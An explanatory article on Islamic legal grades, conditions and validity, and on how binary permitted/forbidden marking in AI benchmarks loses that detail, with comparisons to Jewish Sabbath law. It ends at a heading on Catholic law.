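# Graded and conditional religious rulings reduced to permitted or forbidden in AI evaluation

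## What are the five categories, and what else does a ruling contain?

In Islamic law, a ruling (*hukm*) is a school of religious law's position on where an act falls on a five-grade scale, from obligatory to forbidden, and under which conditions. For example, the Qur'an tells believers to leave off business when the call to Friday prayer sounds, and most jurists conclude that buying and selling at that time is forbidden. For most of them, the ban starts with the second of two calls, after the prayer leader has sat down in the pulpit. Jurists of the Hanafi school start it at the first call, as IslamQA's *It is prohibited buy and sell on Friday after the second adhan for Jumu`ah* explains. The ban binds only people who have to attend the prayer, so women, children and travellers may go on trading, according to Questions on Islam's *Is it haram to do shopping/business at the time of Friday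 prayer?*, which cites the schools' legal manuals. Necessity also lifts the ban, for example when someone needs to buy water to wash with before the prayer or a garment to pray in, according to another IslamQA answer. Kamali's *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, an English-language textbook of legal theory, reports that a seller who ignores the ban sins but that, for most jurists, the buyer still becomes the owner of the goods.

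People ask AI language models about rulings like this one, and researchers who test the models often mark each answer simply as correct or incorrect. The Friday ruling has a grade, a starting time, a class of people it binds, an exception, and a separate answer on whether the sale is valid. Muslim jurists have names for all of these parts and a theory of how they fit together.

### The five grades

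Jurists sort rulings into two kinds, which Kamali translates as "defining law" (*hukm taklifi*) and "declaratory law" (*hukm wad'i*). Defining law grades acts, while declaratory law covers causes, conditions, impediments, concessions and validity.

God, as lawgiver, may demand that a person do something or avoid it, and either demand may be binding or not, which gives four grades. If God leaves the choice open, the act falls in the fifth grade, permissible. Classical jurists defined each grade by what a person earns by doing the act and by not doing it. Reinhart collects their formulas in *Islamic Law as Islamic Ethics*, and the table below lists them with examples from Kamali.

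| Grade | Reward for doing | Punishment for doing | Reward for omitting | Punishment for omitting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory (*wajib*, *fard*) | Yes | No | No | Yes | The daily prayers |
| Recommended (*mandub*) | Yes | No | No | No | Visiting the sick |
| Permissible (*mubah*) | No | No | No | No | A walk in the fresh air |
| Disliked (*makruh*) | No | No | Yes | No | Eating raw garlic just before congregational prayer |
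| Forbidden (*haram*) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Theft |

Each row differs from the one above it in exactly one cell. An obligatory act would be recommended if omitting it were not punished, and a recommended act would be merely permissible if doing it were not rewarded. A permissible act would be disliked if abstaining from it were rewarded, and forbidden if doing it were also punished.

The doctrine is a little messier than the table. Reinhart notes that the rewards for performing an obligation and for avoiding a forbidden act are additions found in most sources but not all. Al-Ghazali, a classical Shafi'i jurist whom Kamali cites often, denied that punishment was essential to obligation. In his view, if God makes an act obligatory and mentions no penalty for omitting it, the act is still obligatory. Neglecting some recommended acts also brings blame but no punishment, a consequence the table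 has no column for. One such act is attending congregational prayers, which belongs to the "emphatic" practice of the Prophet. Jurists even disagreed about whether permissible acts belong on the scale, since such acts involve no legal demand.

Reinhart reads the five grades as an explicit rejection of a moral world divided into good and bad. The Mu'tazilites, a theological school, had proposed something close to that division, with obligation as a third category. They argued that people sort acts this way by instinct and that the instinct reflects what the acts are really like. Their opponents, the Ash'arites, agreed that people have this instinct but denied that it was accurate, because it might come from self-interest or conditioning. Reinhart also gives a social reason for the scheme. In the first two Islamic centuries, moral perfectionists, the most extreme of whom were the Kharijites,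 pressed for a community of saints, but a growing empire could not be run that way. Under the five-grade scheme, the obligatory and the forbidden set the minimum for belonging to the community, and the recommended and the disliked guide people who want to do better than that.

Every act, including a new one, must be placed in one of the five categories. When people in Mecca began drinking coffee, jurists there had to decide which category it belonged to, according to a textbook chapter titled *Islamic Law*. An Ottoman decree reportedly prohibited coffee in 1544, but it had no lasting effect, and coffee's opponents had lost by the middle of the century. Where the sources give no ruling, most jurists presume that a beneficial act is permissible until someone shows otherwise, though some Mu'tazilites presumed the reverse. Kamali names relations between the sexes as an exception, since these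 are presumed prohibited until marriage removes the prohibition.

A reader also can't take the grade straight from the wording of scripture. The Qur'anic verse right after the ban on Friday trade orders worshippers to scatter over the earth once the prayer is over, but jurists read this imperative as only permission. Another verse commands people to put loans in writing, but the passage goes on to say that someone trusted with a deposit should hand it back faithfully. This implies that parties who trust each other can do without the document, so jurists grade written loan contracts as recommended. Jurists imposed the five grades as a summary of much more varied language. A single chapter of one famous legal manual uses 109 different terms for assessing acts, by a count that Reinhart cites.

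### The Hanafi scale, and duties that a community shares

The Hanafi school has seven grades because it splits both the obligatory and the disliked in two, according to the strength of the evidence behind each ruling. An act is *fard* when a clear and definitive text commands it, and *wajib* when the command rests on evidence that leaves some room for doubt, such as a solitary report about the Prophet, meaning one not transmitted widely enough to be beyond question. The pilgrimage to Mecca is *fard*, while the *witr* prayer, which closes the late-evening prayers, is *wajib*. Other schools use the two words as synonyms.

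Hanafis must perform both *fard* and *wajib* acts, and sin by wilfully neglecting either. But a person who denies that a *fard* act is binding becomes an unbeliever, while a person who denies the same of a *wajib* act is only a transgressor. The distinction also affects whether a prayer is valid. An obligatory prayer without the bowing is invalid. If the worshipper instead leaves out the recitation of the Qur'an's opening chapter, the prayer is valid but deficient for Hanafis and invalid for the majority. Kamali treats the dispute over the two terms as mostly one of form, and al-Ghazali likewise did not object to extra terms once everyone knew what they meant. That view is hard to accept entirely, because a prayer without the recitation fulfils the duty in one school but not in the others.

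Hanafis split the disliked along the same line. *Makruh tanzihi* is the mild form, close to the permissible, and matches what the other schools mean by disliked. *Makruh tahrimi*, "disliked to the degree of prohibition", covers acts prohibited in binding terms, but on evidence open to some doubt. Most jurists would call such an act forbidden. Kamali's example is men wearing gold and silk. In the report on this, the Prophet calls both *haram* (forbidden) for men, but Hanafis place them one grade lower because the report is a solitary one. The consequence of committing such an act is not entirely clear, since Kamali writes in one place that it brings punishment, as a forbidden act does, and in another that it brings moral blame without punishment. According to Questions on Islam, Hanafis also give this grade to trade during the Friday call, because the objection is to missing the sermon and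 not to the sale itself.

An act can change grade while someone is doing it. A voluntary fast is recommended, but Hanafis hold that finishing it becomes obligatory once begun, and that anyone who breaks it off must make up the day later. Shafi'is allow the person to stop.

All schools distinguish between duties that fall on each person and duties that fall on the community. The daily prayers are an individual obligation (*fard 'ayn*), which in principle nobody can perform for someone else. Funeral prayers, putting out fires, building hospitals, giving testimony and serving as a judge are communal obligations (*fard kifaya*). If some people see to them, everyone else is free of the duty, though only those who took part earn the merit. So whether a person must do something can depend on whether others are doing it. Kamali gives the example of a town with only one scholar qualified to derive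 law from its sources, where the communal duty to derive it becomes that scholar's individual obligation.

Obligations also differ in timing and amount. Each daily prayer has its own window of time, whereas the pilgrimage can be made at any point in a person's life. The alms tax (*zakah*) has a set rate and remains a debt if unpaid. Support for close relatives has no set amount, and unpaid support does not become a debt of that kind.

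### Causes, conditions, impediments and concessions

Declaratory law determines when a graded ruling applies. Kamali defines its three basic terms by how their presence or absence affects the ruling. The ruling applies when its cause (*sabab*) is present and lapses when the cause is absent. A condition (*shart*) must be present for the ruling to apply, but its presence alone does not make the ruling apply. An impediment (*mani'*) blocks the ruling even when the cause and the condition are both present.

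The noon prayer has a cause, conditions and impediments. Its cause is the sun's decline from its highest point, which no worshipper controls. Washing beforehand is a condition, because it does not oblige anyone to pray but prayer is invalid without it. Menstruation is an impediment, so a menstruating woman has no duty to perform the prayer even though its time has come. Jurists also distinguish conditions, which are outside the act, from pillars (*rukn*), which are parts of it, such as bowing in prayer.

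Jurists can disagree about what counts as an impediment. Deliberate and hostile killing makes the killer liable to retaliation. Most jurists count fatherhood as an impediment, so a father who kills his son does not face retaliation, though he may face some other punishment. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, disagreed.

A cause has its effect whatever the parties intend. A man who marries owes his wife a dower and maintenance even if the contract excludes them. The parties can add conditions, such as where the couple will live, within limits that differ between schools. Only the Hanbalis uphold a clause that binds the husband to monogamy; the majority reject it as an attempt to forbid something God has permitted.

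Jurists also distinguish the standard rule (*'azima*) from the concession (*rukhsa*), a relaxation that God grants in hard circumstances. Every competent adult must fast during Ramadan, but a traveller may break the fast. The standard rule applies again when the journey ends. A starving person may eat the flesh of an animal found dead, which is otherwise forbidden, and a person under duress may say words of unbelief.

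A ruling is a concession only if it departs from a standard rule that the person could have followed. Al-Ghazali applied this to dry ablution, in which worshippers use clean earth or sand instead of washing with water. He counted it as a concession when the weather is dangerously cold, since washing is still possible, but not when there is no water, since a person who cannot wash has no duty to be excused from.

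How much hardship it takes to lift a prohibition depends on why the act is forbidden. Jurists separate acts forbidden for their own sake, such as drinking wine, from acts forbidden because of something they lead to or come with. Only dire, life-threatening necessity excuses drinking wine. Looking at another person's private parts is forbidden because it may lead to illicit sex, so a lesser need can excuse it. For example, a physician may examine a patient's private parts even when the illness is far from fatal.

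### Forbidden and still valid

Validity is a separate question from the five categories. A valid (*sahih*) act has its legal or ritual effect, so a valid prayer discharges the duty to pray and a valid sale transfers ownership, while a void (*batil*) act has no effect. Most schools recognise nothing in between, but for contracts Hanafis add a third status, irregular (*fasid*), when the pillars are sound but a condition is missing. Most schools treat a sale without a stated price as void. Hanafis treat it as irregular, and the parties can repair it by agreeing on the price afterwards. Hanafis also treat a marriage without witnesses as irregular, and the couple must cure the defect or separate. If the marriage has been consummated, the wife keeps her dower and the children are legitimate, but she has no claim to maintenance and neither spouse inherits from the other.

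An act can therefore be forbidden and valid at once. The textbook case is prayer on usurped land, which is land seized from its owner. Jurists agree that nobody may pray there, but they disagree about whether such a prayer is valid. IslamWeb's *Prayer in a Mosque Built on a Usurped Land* (2022) quotes a legal encyclopedia's account of the disagreement. Hanafis, Malikis and Shafi'is hold the prayer valid because the prohibition concerns being on the land, not prayer itself. In their view, the worshipper earns the reward of the prayer and bears the sin of the trespass. The predominant Hanbali view is that the prayer is invalid because it is an act of worship performed in a prohibited manner, and the encyclopedia compares it to prayer or fasting by a menstruating woman. The medieval Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi, quoted in IslamWeb's *Perform ‘Eed prayer on a piece of land that could be usurped*,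 says that some Mu'tazilites also held the prayer invalid.

In Shi'i law, the ruling also depends on what the worshipper knew. *Islamic Laws*, the handbook of the Shi'i authority Ali al-Sistani, holds the prayer valid if the worshipper did not know or had forgotten that the place was usurped. If the worshipper knew, the handbook rules the prayer invalid as an "obligatory precaution". It applies the same precaution to a usurper who has forgotten the theft and prays on the land.

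The Friday sale has the same structure, but the sources disagree about which schools uphold it. Kamali writes that the majority treat the sale as effective and lists two dissenters, the Hanbalis and the Zahiris, a school known for rejecting analogy. Questions on Islam also reports that Hanafis and Shafi'is uphold the sale and Hanbalis do not, but it adds that Malikis annul it, and it cites Maliki manuals among its references. The Maliki position is therefore uncertain. Kamali's work is more scholarly but covers the matter in one sentence, whereas the Questions on Islam page goes through the schools one at a time.

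Whether a forbidden sale is still valid again depends on why it is forbidden. Selling an animal found dead is forbidden in itself, so the sale is void and neither party acquires anything. Selling a coat is normally lawful, and it becomes forbidden at the time of the Friday call to prayer only because the seller should be at the prayer. Most jurists hold that the seller sins but the sale is valid, so the buyer keeps the coat.

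### Schools, rulings and fatwas

A school (*madhhab*) is an established tradition of legal reasoning. According to Reinhart, the four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) had settled by the end of the eleventh century. Each is named after an early jurist, and all four work from the Qur'an, reports of what the Prophet said and did, scholarly consensus, and analogy. In the standard example of analogy, the Qur'an forbids wine made from grapes, and if it does so because wine intoxicates, whisky is forbidden too. The schools differ over how to use these sources. Most Hanbalis, for instance, accept as binding consensus only what the Prophet's companions agreed on, while most Hanafis also accept the agreement of scholars in any generation. Such differences partly explain why two schools can grade the same act differently.

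Jurists did not present the results as certain. Al-Juwayni, another classical theorist, held that such knowledge is suppositional, and that only the duty to act on it is certain once a jurist has reached it by the proper method.

A ruling states what a school holds about a type of act. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a particular person, taking that person's circumstances into account. *Praying on usurped land*, from the Egyptian fatwa-issuing institution Dar Al-Ifta, shows the difference. The asker described a mosque that some residents had built during the holidays on land belonging to the city council. The council had ordered its removal, and four other mosques stood within 300 metres. The fatwa begins with the general ruling. Usurpation is prohibited, and jurists agree that praying on usurped land is too, but they hold two opinions on whether the prayer is valid. The fatwa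 then concludes that if the asker's account is accurate and the residents certainly encroached on the land, this is usurpation, the building must come down, and praying in this mosque is unlawful. It answers the asker's question about whether people may pray there without choosing between the two opinions on validity.

A fatwa can also depart from the ruling its audience is used to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the fatwa committee of MUIS, Singapore's Islamic council, allowed Friday prayers before *zawal*, when the sun passes its highest point. Most scholars, and the Shafi'i school in particular, consider Friday prayers at that time invalid. In its *Explanation by the Fatwa Committee on the Fatwa Friday Prayer before zawal*, the committee acknowledges the confusion and anxiety that followed and assures worshippers that their prayer remains valid. Anyone who checked the fatwa against a Shafi'i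 manual would find a contradiction, but the committee holds that new and complex circumstances justified it.

Reinhart explains that a judge's decision settles the case before the judge and nobody may reopen it, but the decision sets no precedent because the judge may have been wrong.

The idea that the right answer depends on who is asking goes back to reports about the Prophet. In *Sunan Abi Dawud 2387*, an entry in one of the main Sunni collections of such reports, a man asks whether someone who is fasting may embrace his wife, and the Prophet permits it. When another man asks the same question, the Prophet forbids it. The narrator adds that the first man was old and the second young. The report mentions no other difference between them and gives no reason for the two answers.

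The compiler placed the report under a chapter heading that describes the act as *disliked* for a young person, although the narration itself uses the word "forbade", so even here somebody had to decide on the grade. The report's reliability is also open to question, since the modern scholar al-Albani graded it weak, according to a note on the same text in a later collection, *Mishkat al-Masabih 2006*. It is safer to use the report to illustrate how jurists think about askers than to prove what the Prophet said.

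### How researchers mark a model's answer

Tests of language models start from a fixed question, usually with no person asking it. A benchmark is a set of such questions, put to different models in the same wording so that researchers can compare their scores. Each question has a reference answer, which the test treats as right. If the question is multiple choice, a simple program can check the model's choice against the answer key. If the model answers in its own words, someone has to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. Human markers are slow and expensive, so researchers often give this job to a second language model, the judge model. It receives the question, the reference answer, the tested model's answer and marking instructions, and returns a label. The label is often binary, correct or incorrect, and the tested model's score is the share of its answers labeled correct.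 Suppose the question is whether a sale made during the call to Friday prayer is valid, and the reference answer is "valid, but sinful". A model that replies "yes, it is valid" has given half of that answer, but with binary labels the judge model can only mark it correct or incorrect.

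## What is lost when a ruling is reduced to permitted or forbidden?

Labelling acts "permitted" or "forbidden" reduces five grades to two, so the labeller must decide how to divide them. If only forbidden acts count as "forbidden", the other four grades merge into "permitted". If disliked acts also count as "forbidden", because believers ought to avoid them, three grades are "permitted" and two are "forbidden". Jurists disagree about how many of the grades the word *halal* (lawful) covers, so their usage doesn't settle the choice.

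| Grade | Label if only forbidden acts count as forbidden | Label if disliked acts count too | Is omitting the act a sin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Permitted | Permitted | Yes |
| Recommended | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| Permissible | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| Disliked | Permitted | Forbidden | No |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | No |

Where an evaluation draws the line between "permitted" and "forbidden" can exaggerate a disagreement or erase it. Hanafis grade the wearing of gold by men as *makruh tahrimi*, disliked to the degree of prohibition, while most other jurists call it forbidden. If only the forbidden grade is labeled "forbidden", the Hanafi ruling becomes "permitted", although all of these jurists tell men not to wear gold. If disliked acts are also labeled "forbidden", all the rulings get the same label and the difference between the schools is lost.

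Entropy gives a rough measure of the loss. It expresses, in bits, how uncertain a person is before learning the right answer. If the five grades are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Under the four-and-one cut, the labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their entropy is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits. Under the three-and-two cut, it is 0.97 bits. A person who learns only the label misses 1.60 bits under the first cut and 1.35 bits under the second, which is more than half of the information in the grade in both cases.

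With the four-and-one cut, all of that loss is on one side, because "forbidden" still identifies the grade exactly while "permitted" could mean any of four grades. The three-and-two cut loses information on both sides, since "permitted" could mean any of three grades and "forbidden" either of two.

The equal likelihoods are only for illustration. If six in ten questions were about permissible acts and one in ten were about each of the other four grades, the entropy would start at 1.77 bits and fall to 0.47 or 0.72. Entropy also treats all confusions alike, but a believer would think it worse to mistake an obligatory act for a permissible one than to mistake a recommended act for a merely permissible one, because the first mistake may lead to a sin and the second to a missed reward.

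### What "permitted" can hide

An obligatory act is also permitted, in the sense that nobody sins by doing it. Suppose a test asks whether a Muslim may perform the noon prayer, and the reference answer is "permitted". A model that answers "yes, it's optional" matches the reference, even though the prayer is obligatory. If the five grades are equally likely and four of them count as permitted, a model that answered "permitted" to everything would be right 80% of the time, compared with 20% if it had to name the grade and always gave the same one.

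A second yes-or-no question, whether a person may omit the act, recovers part of what is missing. It separates obligatory acts from all others, as the last column of the table shows. Together, the two questions divide the scale into acts a person must do, acts a person must avoid, and the three grades in between. Those three stay merged because neither doing nor omitting such acts is a sin.

A test can miss a disagreement between schools if it covers only whether an act is permitted, and not whether omitting it is permitted. Hanafis hold that a person who has begun a voluntary fast must finish it, while Shafi'is allow the person to stop. Both schools agree that the person may finish the fast, but they give opposite answers on whether the person may stop.

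Some rulings don't fit either label, "permitted" or "forbidden". *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of rulings from the four Sunni schools, and one of its questions concerns the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet prayed this prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad, the founders of the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, took this as a precedent and considered the prayer prescribed. Abu Hanifa and Malik held that it was a special privilege of the Prophet, so for everyone else the prayer is "not prescribed".

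"Not prescribed" means that the law did not institute the prayer, not that a person who performs it sins. Many jurists hold that an act of worship needs a text behind it, and some of them may also call such a prayer disliked or forbidden, but that conclusion needs its own argument. A marker with only two labels must either attribute that conclusion to Abu Hanifa and Malik or record them as permitting something they did not endorse. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their own marking simplified rulings in a related way, because their instructions to the judge model did not account for grade terms, such as *wajib*, that differ in meaning between schools.

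Outside worship, the step from "no text" to "forbidden" is harder to justify, since most jurists presume that beneficial acts are permissible. The Shi'i tradition also debates this. *On Prohibition and Permission*, a classical text, opens with Abu Ja'far's statement that "everything is permitted". Al-Mufid's commentary adds that reason by itself prohibits some things, such as injustice, and that only a text can decide the rest.

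### Dropped conditions

Many rulings have the form "permitted if C", where C is a condition. In strict logic this leaves open what happens when C fails, but jurists usually mean that the act is then forbidden. Shortening the ruling to "permitted" gives the right answer when C holds and the wrong one when it fails. Similarly, shortening "forbidden unless N", where N is a necessity, to "forbidden" gives the right answer in ordinary cases but the wrong one in the emergencies the exception was made for.

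"Permitted if a certain condition holds" and "forbidden unless that condition holds" can be two wordings of the same ruling. One person can therefore summarize the ruling as "permitted" and another as "forbidden". This happened with an Indonesian fatwa on a vaccine.

In August 2018 the Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI), the country's most authoritative Islamic body, answered a request from the health ministry about a measles and rubella vaccine made by the Serum Institute of India. MUI (2018) ruled that the vaccine is forbidden because its production uses pig-derived material, including gelatin from pig skin and the enzyme trypsin from pig pancreas. It also ruled that using the vaccine is permitted "at this time" because there was a necessity, nobody had found a halal and pure alternative, and trustworthy experts had explained the danger of leaving people unimmunised. The permission ends if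 a halal and pure vaccine is found.

Health officials told MUI that no alternative vaccine was available, because a Japanese manufacturer made only enough for Japan and the World Health Organization had not yet recommended a Chinese product. If either fact had changed, the permission could have ended without any jurist changing their view of the law. A test with "permitted" as its reference answer could go out of date in the same way.

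News outlets shortened the ruling to "forbidden" in some reports and "permitted" in others. The New Daily's *Indonesia's top Islamic body issues fatwa against measles vaccine* (2018) called the vaccine "religiously forbidden" in its headline and mentioned the permission further down. Years later, AFP's *Vitamins over vaccines misinformation entrenched amid Indonesia measles surge* summarised the same fatwa as declaring vaccines permissible for the sake of public health, even with pig gelatin in them. A short summary can include both halves of the ruling. The day after the fatwa, a Jakarta Post headline (2018) reported that the vaccine contained a forbidden substance but that Muslims could use it.

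Even "permitted" was arguably too weak. At a public discussion a few weeks later, Ma'ruf Amin, who led MUI, cited a 2016 MUI fatwa that makes immunisation obligatory when the disease threatens lasting disability (summarised by the state vaccine maker in Bio Farma's *Ma'ruf Amin*, 2018). So the same injection is forbidden when a halal vaccine is available, permitted when there is none, and obligatory when the danger is grave enough.

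### Who is harmed by each mistake

When people hear "forbidden unless necessary" as "forbidden", the harm falls largely on people who never asked the question. *Indonesian fatwa causes immunization rates to drop* (Rochmyaningsih, 2018) reported that vaccination coverage had reached 95% in the campaign's first phase, on Java, but only 68% in the second phase, which was still under way on the other islands. MUI had said that parents could have their children vaccinated, but many local clerics and confused parents decided against it.

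The two figures come from different islands, and the campaign had not finished, so they can't show how much of the gap was due to the fatwa. Some people who refused the vaccine also knew about the exception and still didn't want to rely on it. In Aceh, the only Indonesian province that applies Islamic law, the acting governor had postponed vaccination until MUI declared the vaccine halal. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported in September that the permission was apparently not enough for the province.

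The problem has outlasted that campaign. By September 2025, a measles outbreak on the island of Madura had infected more than 2,600 children that year and killed 20, according to AP's *Halal concerns drive vaccine hesitancy as Indonesia fights measles outbreak* (2025). The article lists doubts about pig-derived ingredients as one obstacle among others. One mother there delayed her two-year-old son's second dose because the vaccine was not halal, then agreed to it after seeing local children in hospital, in effect reaching the exception on her own. In Aceh, only 20.8% of children were fully immunised in 2023, according to *Understanding the influence of religious and safety concerns*, whose local researchers linked worries about the measles vaccine closely to religion.

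The opposite mistake, hearing "permitted if C" as "permitted", mostly harms the person who asked. MUI quotes the jurist al-Nawawi on medicines that contain impure substances. He allowed them only when no pure substitute exists, and only if the patient knows enough medicine to judge this or a Muslim doctor confirms it. Where a substitute exists, he considered the impure medicine forbidden and reported no disagreement. A patient who hears only that Islam permits such medicines, and who could easily have bought a pure one, breaks the rule they were trying to follow. Dropping the condition also removes a reason to look for a better option. In its fatwa, MUI told the government that it must guarantee a supply of halal vaccines, and it would have had little reason to do so if the existing vaccine were simply lawful.

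### Mistaking forbidden for invalid

With only two labels, readers can also confuse an act's grade with its validity. "You can't sell during the Friday call" could mean that selling then is sinful or that the sale is invalid. A man is forbidden to marry a divorced woman solely so that she can return to her first husband, but some jurists hold that such a marriage is valid. Under that view, a couple who took "forbidden" to mean "invalid" would wrongly believe that they were not married.

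People can also wrongly infer an act's grade from its validity. A Hanafi who learns only that a prayer is valid without the Qur'an's opening chapter may conclude that leaving the chapter out is fine, although Islam and Ihsan's *Acts of A Mukallaf* describes such a prayer as disliked.

Marking instructions can blur the difference between whether an act is permitted and whether it is valid. *SAHM* (2026) is a benchmark of Arabic questions on finance and Islamic law, and its judge model awards up to four points out of ten for the "core ruling" and its justification. The instructions list both permissibility or prohibition and validity or invalidity as examples of a core ruling. If the reference answer is that a sale is forbidden but valid, the judge model has to score two separate facts from the same four points, with no instruction on how to divide the points between them. It scores conditions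 and exceptions separately, for up to two points.

### Would a third label help?

Adding a third label between permitted and forbidden seems an obvious fix. In *Halal-NeSyNet*, Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya (2026) presented a classifier that labels packaged food halal, non-halal or *mushbooh* (doubtful). Several of the earlier systems they compare it with had only the labels halal and haram, and two of those reached at least 99% accuracy.

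The third label, doubtful, exists because manufacturers can make some additives, such as the emulsifier E471, from plants, microbes or animals. A rule-based program splits the ingredient list into clauses at the commas and semicolons. It labels the product non-halal if a clause names something like pork fat or gives an animal source for one of these additives. An additive of uncertain origin counts as halal only if its own clause gives a plant, microbial or certified halal source. Otherwise the product is doubtful, unless its packaging carries a halal, vegan or vegetarian tag. For example, if a list contains shortening from "certified plant-based palm oil" followed by plain E471, the product is doubtful because "plant-based" describes only the shortening. A warehouse holds doubtful products until someone has checked the documents.

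For a ruling of the form "halal if the additive comes from a plant", the program has to attach the condition to the right ingredient. Simple text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words and ignore clause boundaries, were bad at this. They got 86 to 87% of test items right overall but labelled between 13 and 22% of the non-halal and doubtful items as halal. Fauzan and colleagues also wrote 180 sets of three ingredient lists that differed only in the wording attached to the additive. The simple classifiers got all three right in at most 26% of the sets. When a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, also received a summary of what the program had found in each clause, it got all three right in 99.67% of the sets.

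The same program produced both the summaries and the correct labels, and templates generated 91% of the items. The result therefore shows that a classifier can apply a condition once another program has parsed it. It is not evidence of knowledge of Islamic law, and Fauzan and colleagues do not claim that it is.

*Mushbooh* (doubtful) marks missing information, whereas a disliked act stays disliked even when every fact is known. A doubtful biscuit is either halal or non-halal, and the supplier's certificate settles which. The program would label raw garlic halal because its origin is not in doubt, but eating it just before congregational prayer is still disliked because of the timing. The third label therefore helps with conditions that nobody has checked yet, but it doesn't distinguish the grades that were merged. An "it depends" label in a test of religious questions would have the same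 weakness, and it would also leave out what the answer depends on.

The classifier also shows why always erring on the side of "forbidden" cannot fix the problem. In a warehouse, food wrongly labelled "halal" can contaminate a certified storage area, whereas a wrong "hold" only delays a shipment. Fauzan and colleagues therefore penalised wrong "halal" labels more heavily in training, but this slightly lowered accuracy and did not reduce those errors. Sending uncertain cases to a person looked more promising. In a simulation, the system cleared food automatically only when it was at least 85% confident that the food was halal. It cleared about half of the cargo, and fewer than 1% of the cleared items were not halal. Delay can do more harm in a measles outbreak, because a child may catch the disease while waiting for a decision.

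### When two labels are enough

Jurists use "permitted" in a broad sense that can include obligatory acts. Al-Dardir, whom MUI quotes in its fatwa, describes food permitted by necessity as food a person may eat, and notes that eating it is sometimes obligatory. The legal maxim that necessity permits prohibited things is equally broad. A model that calls an obligatory act "permitted" may be following this usage, so marking it wrong would be unfair unless the question asked for the grade.

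Many askers also need only a yes or no. Someone about to eat a dish may want to know whether eating it would be a sin, and the four-and-one cut is enough for that, since only forbidden acts bring punishment for doing them. A qualified scholar may give an equally short answer. The Egyptian fatwa about the mosque on council land ended by calling prayer there unlawful, without deciding whether such a prayer would be valid. But the scholars knew the details of the case and had applied the conditions before giving that answer. A short answer is much riskier for an unknown reader whose circumstances may differ.

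For the same reason, AFP's use of "permissible" probably did little harm in practice. AP reported that in September 2025 an MUI official on Madura was still asking the government to find a halal vaccine, which suggests that the condition for the permission still held.

Reducing a ruling to permitted or forbidden is harmless when the question is only whether doing the act is a sin, when the question includes every circumstance that could change the answer, and when the relevant schools fall on the same side of a stated line between the two categories. "May I drink wine with dinner?" meets these conditions because the jurists forbid wine and an ordinary dinner involves no life-threatening necessity. "May I have my child vaccinated with this vaccine?" meets them only if the question also includes which vaccines are available and how dangerous the disease is. Even then, a parent who hears "permitted"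 will not learn that vaccination may be a duty.

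## Do rulings in other religions carry grades and conditions too?

Jewish, Catholic, Buddhist and Hindu law all contain rulings that a plain yes or no distorts. Such an answer can lead readers to mistake an act that carries no penalty under Jewish Sabbath law for one that is allowed, or to misjudge whether an act forbidden by Catholic law still takes effect. It also leaves out how Buddhist monastic law grades offences by what happens to the offender, and the separate rules classical Hindu law has for hard times.

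### Jewish law: "exempt" seldom means "permitted"

Jewish law forbids 39 kinds of work on the Sabbath, and anything analogous to them. The medieval jurist Maimonides opens his Sabbath laws by defining his terms (*Mishneh Torah, Sabbath*, available with English notes on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts). A person who is "liable" has broken biblical law. A deliberate offender incurs *karet*, an early death and exclusion from the world to come, or stoning if witnesses had given a warning. Someone who acted unawares owes a sin offering. A person who is "exempt" faces none of these penalties, but the rabbis still forbade the act as a safeguard, and a court could have a deliberate offender flogged. "Permitted" means that a person may set out to do the act.

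The Talmudic sage Samuel taught that "exempt" in Sabbath law means "exempt but forbidden" in all but three cases, though outsiders may take it to mean permitted. The passage is also on Sefaria. The exceptions are draining fluid from an abscess, sitting down in a doorway beside someone who has already trapped a deer by blocking it, and a case concerning snakes. The rules on trapping include all three statuses: liable, exempt but forbidden, and permitted.

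| Status | Biblical penalty? | May a person set out to do it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable | Yes | No | Trapping a snake to use it for medicine |
| Exempt but forbidden | No | No | Trapping a crawling creature for no purpose |
| Exempt and permitted | No | Yes | Trapping a snake so that it won't bite |

Someone who asks whether they may trap a snake on the Sabbath could be bitten if they are told "no". If they are told "yes", they could catch one for medicine and incur the heaviest penalties in the system. Maimonides avoids part of the confusion by calling Samuel's three exceptions simply "permitted".

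Two authorities can also forbid the same act but disagree about how serious it is. The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic law code, makes a person liable for putting out a flame to spare the lamp, the oil or the wick, but exempt if they did it for fear of bandits or for a sick person. Rabbi Yosi holds them liable only for sparing the wick, because putting out the flame then makes charcoal, according to the translation in Posen Library's *Rabbinic Discussions of Prohibited Activities*. Maimonides holds a person liable for putting out a lamp to save the oil. Other medieval authorities, whom the Shulchan Aruch, a later law code, follows, treat this as only a rabbinic prohibition, because the person has no use for the extinguishing itself.

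Both sides would tell someone not to put out the lamp, so their rulings look the same if the only labels are "permitted" and "forbidden". They disagree about a burning coal lying where many people could be hurt. Maimonides holds a person who puts it out liable. On the other view, the rabbinic ban applies only when the public is not in danger, which implies that the person may put the coal out. Saving a life overrides the Sabbath for everyone. What a believer should do can therefore depend on whether a prohibition is biblical or rabbinic.

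Permissions have conditions as well. Maimonides allows a person to drag a bench across bare earth on the Sabbath, even if it might dig a groove, as long as they don't intend to dig one. If the bench is certain to dig a groove, they may not drag it, whatever they intend. A believer told only "yes, you may move furniture" could drag a heavy bench over soft ground and break biblical law.

The right answer can also depend on whether the act has already happened. Jewish jurists distinguish between what a person may do from the outset (*lekhatchila*) and how they judge an act after the fact (*bedi'avad*). Maimonides rules that someone who means to cut a detached plant but cuts a growing one by mistake is "not liable at all." His commentators take this phrase to mean that an act is improper from the outset but goes unpunished. The phrase alone would reassure someone worried about a past mistake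 but mislead someone deciding what to do.

The five Islamic grades have only one category for forbidden acts, so "liable" and "exempt but forbidden" would merge. The Hanafi grade *makruh tahrimi*, disliked to the degree of prohibition, resembles "exempt but forbidden", but Hanafis use it when the evidence for a prohibition leaves room for doubt. A rabbinic safeguard ranks lower than a biblical prohibition because rabbis enacted it, even when the safeguard itself is certain.

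### Catholic law: forbidden acts that work, and some that don't

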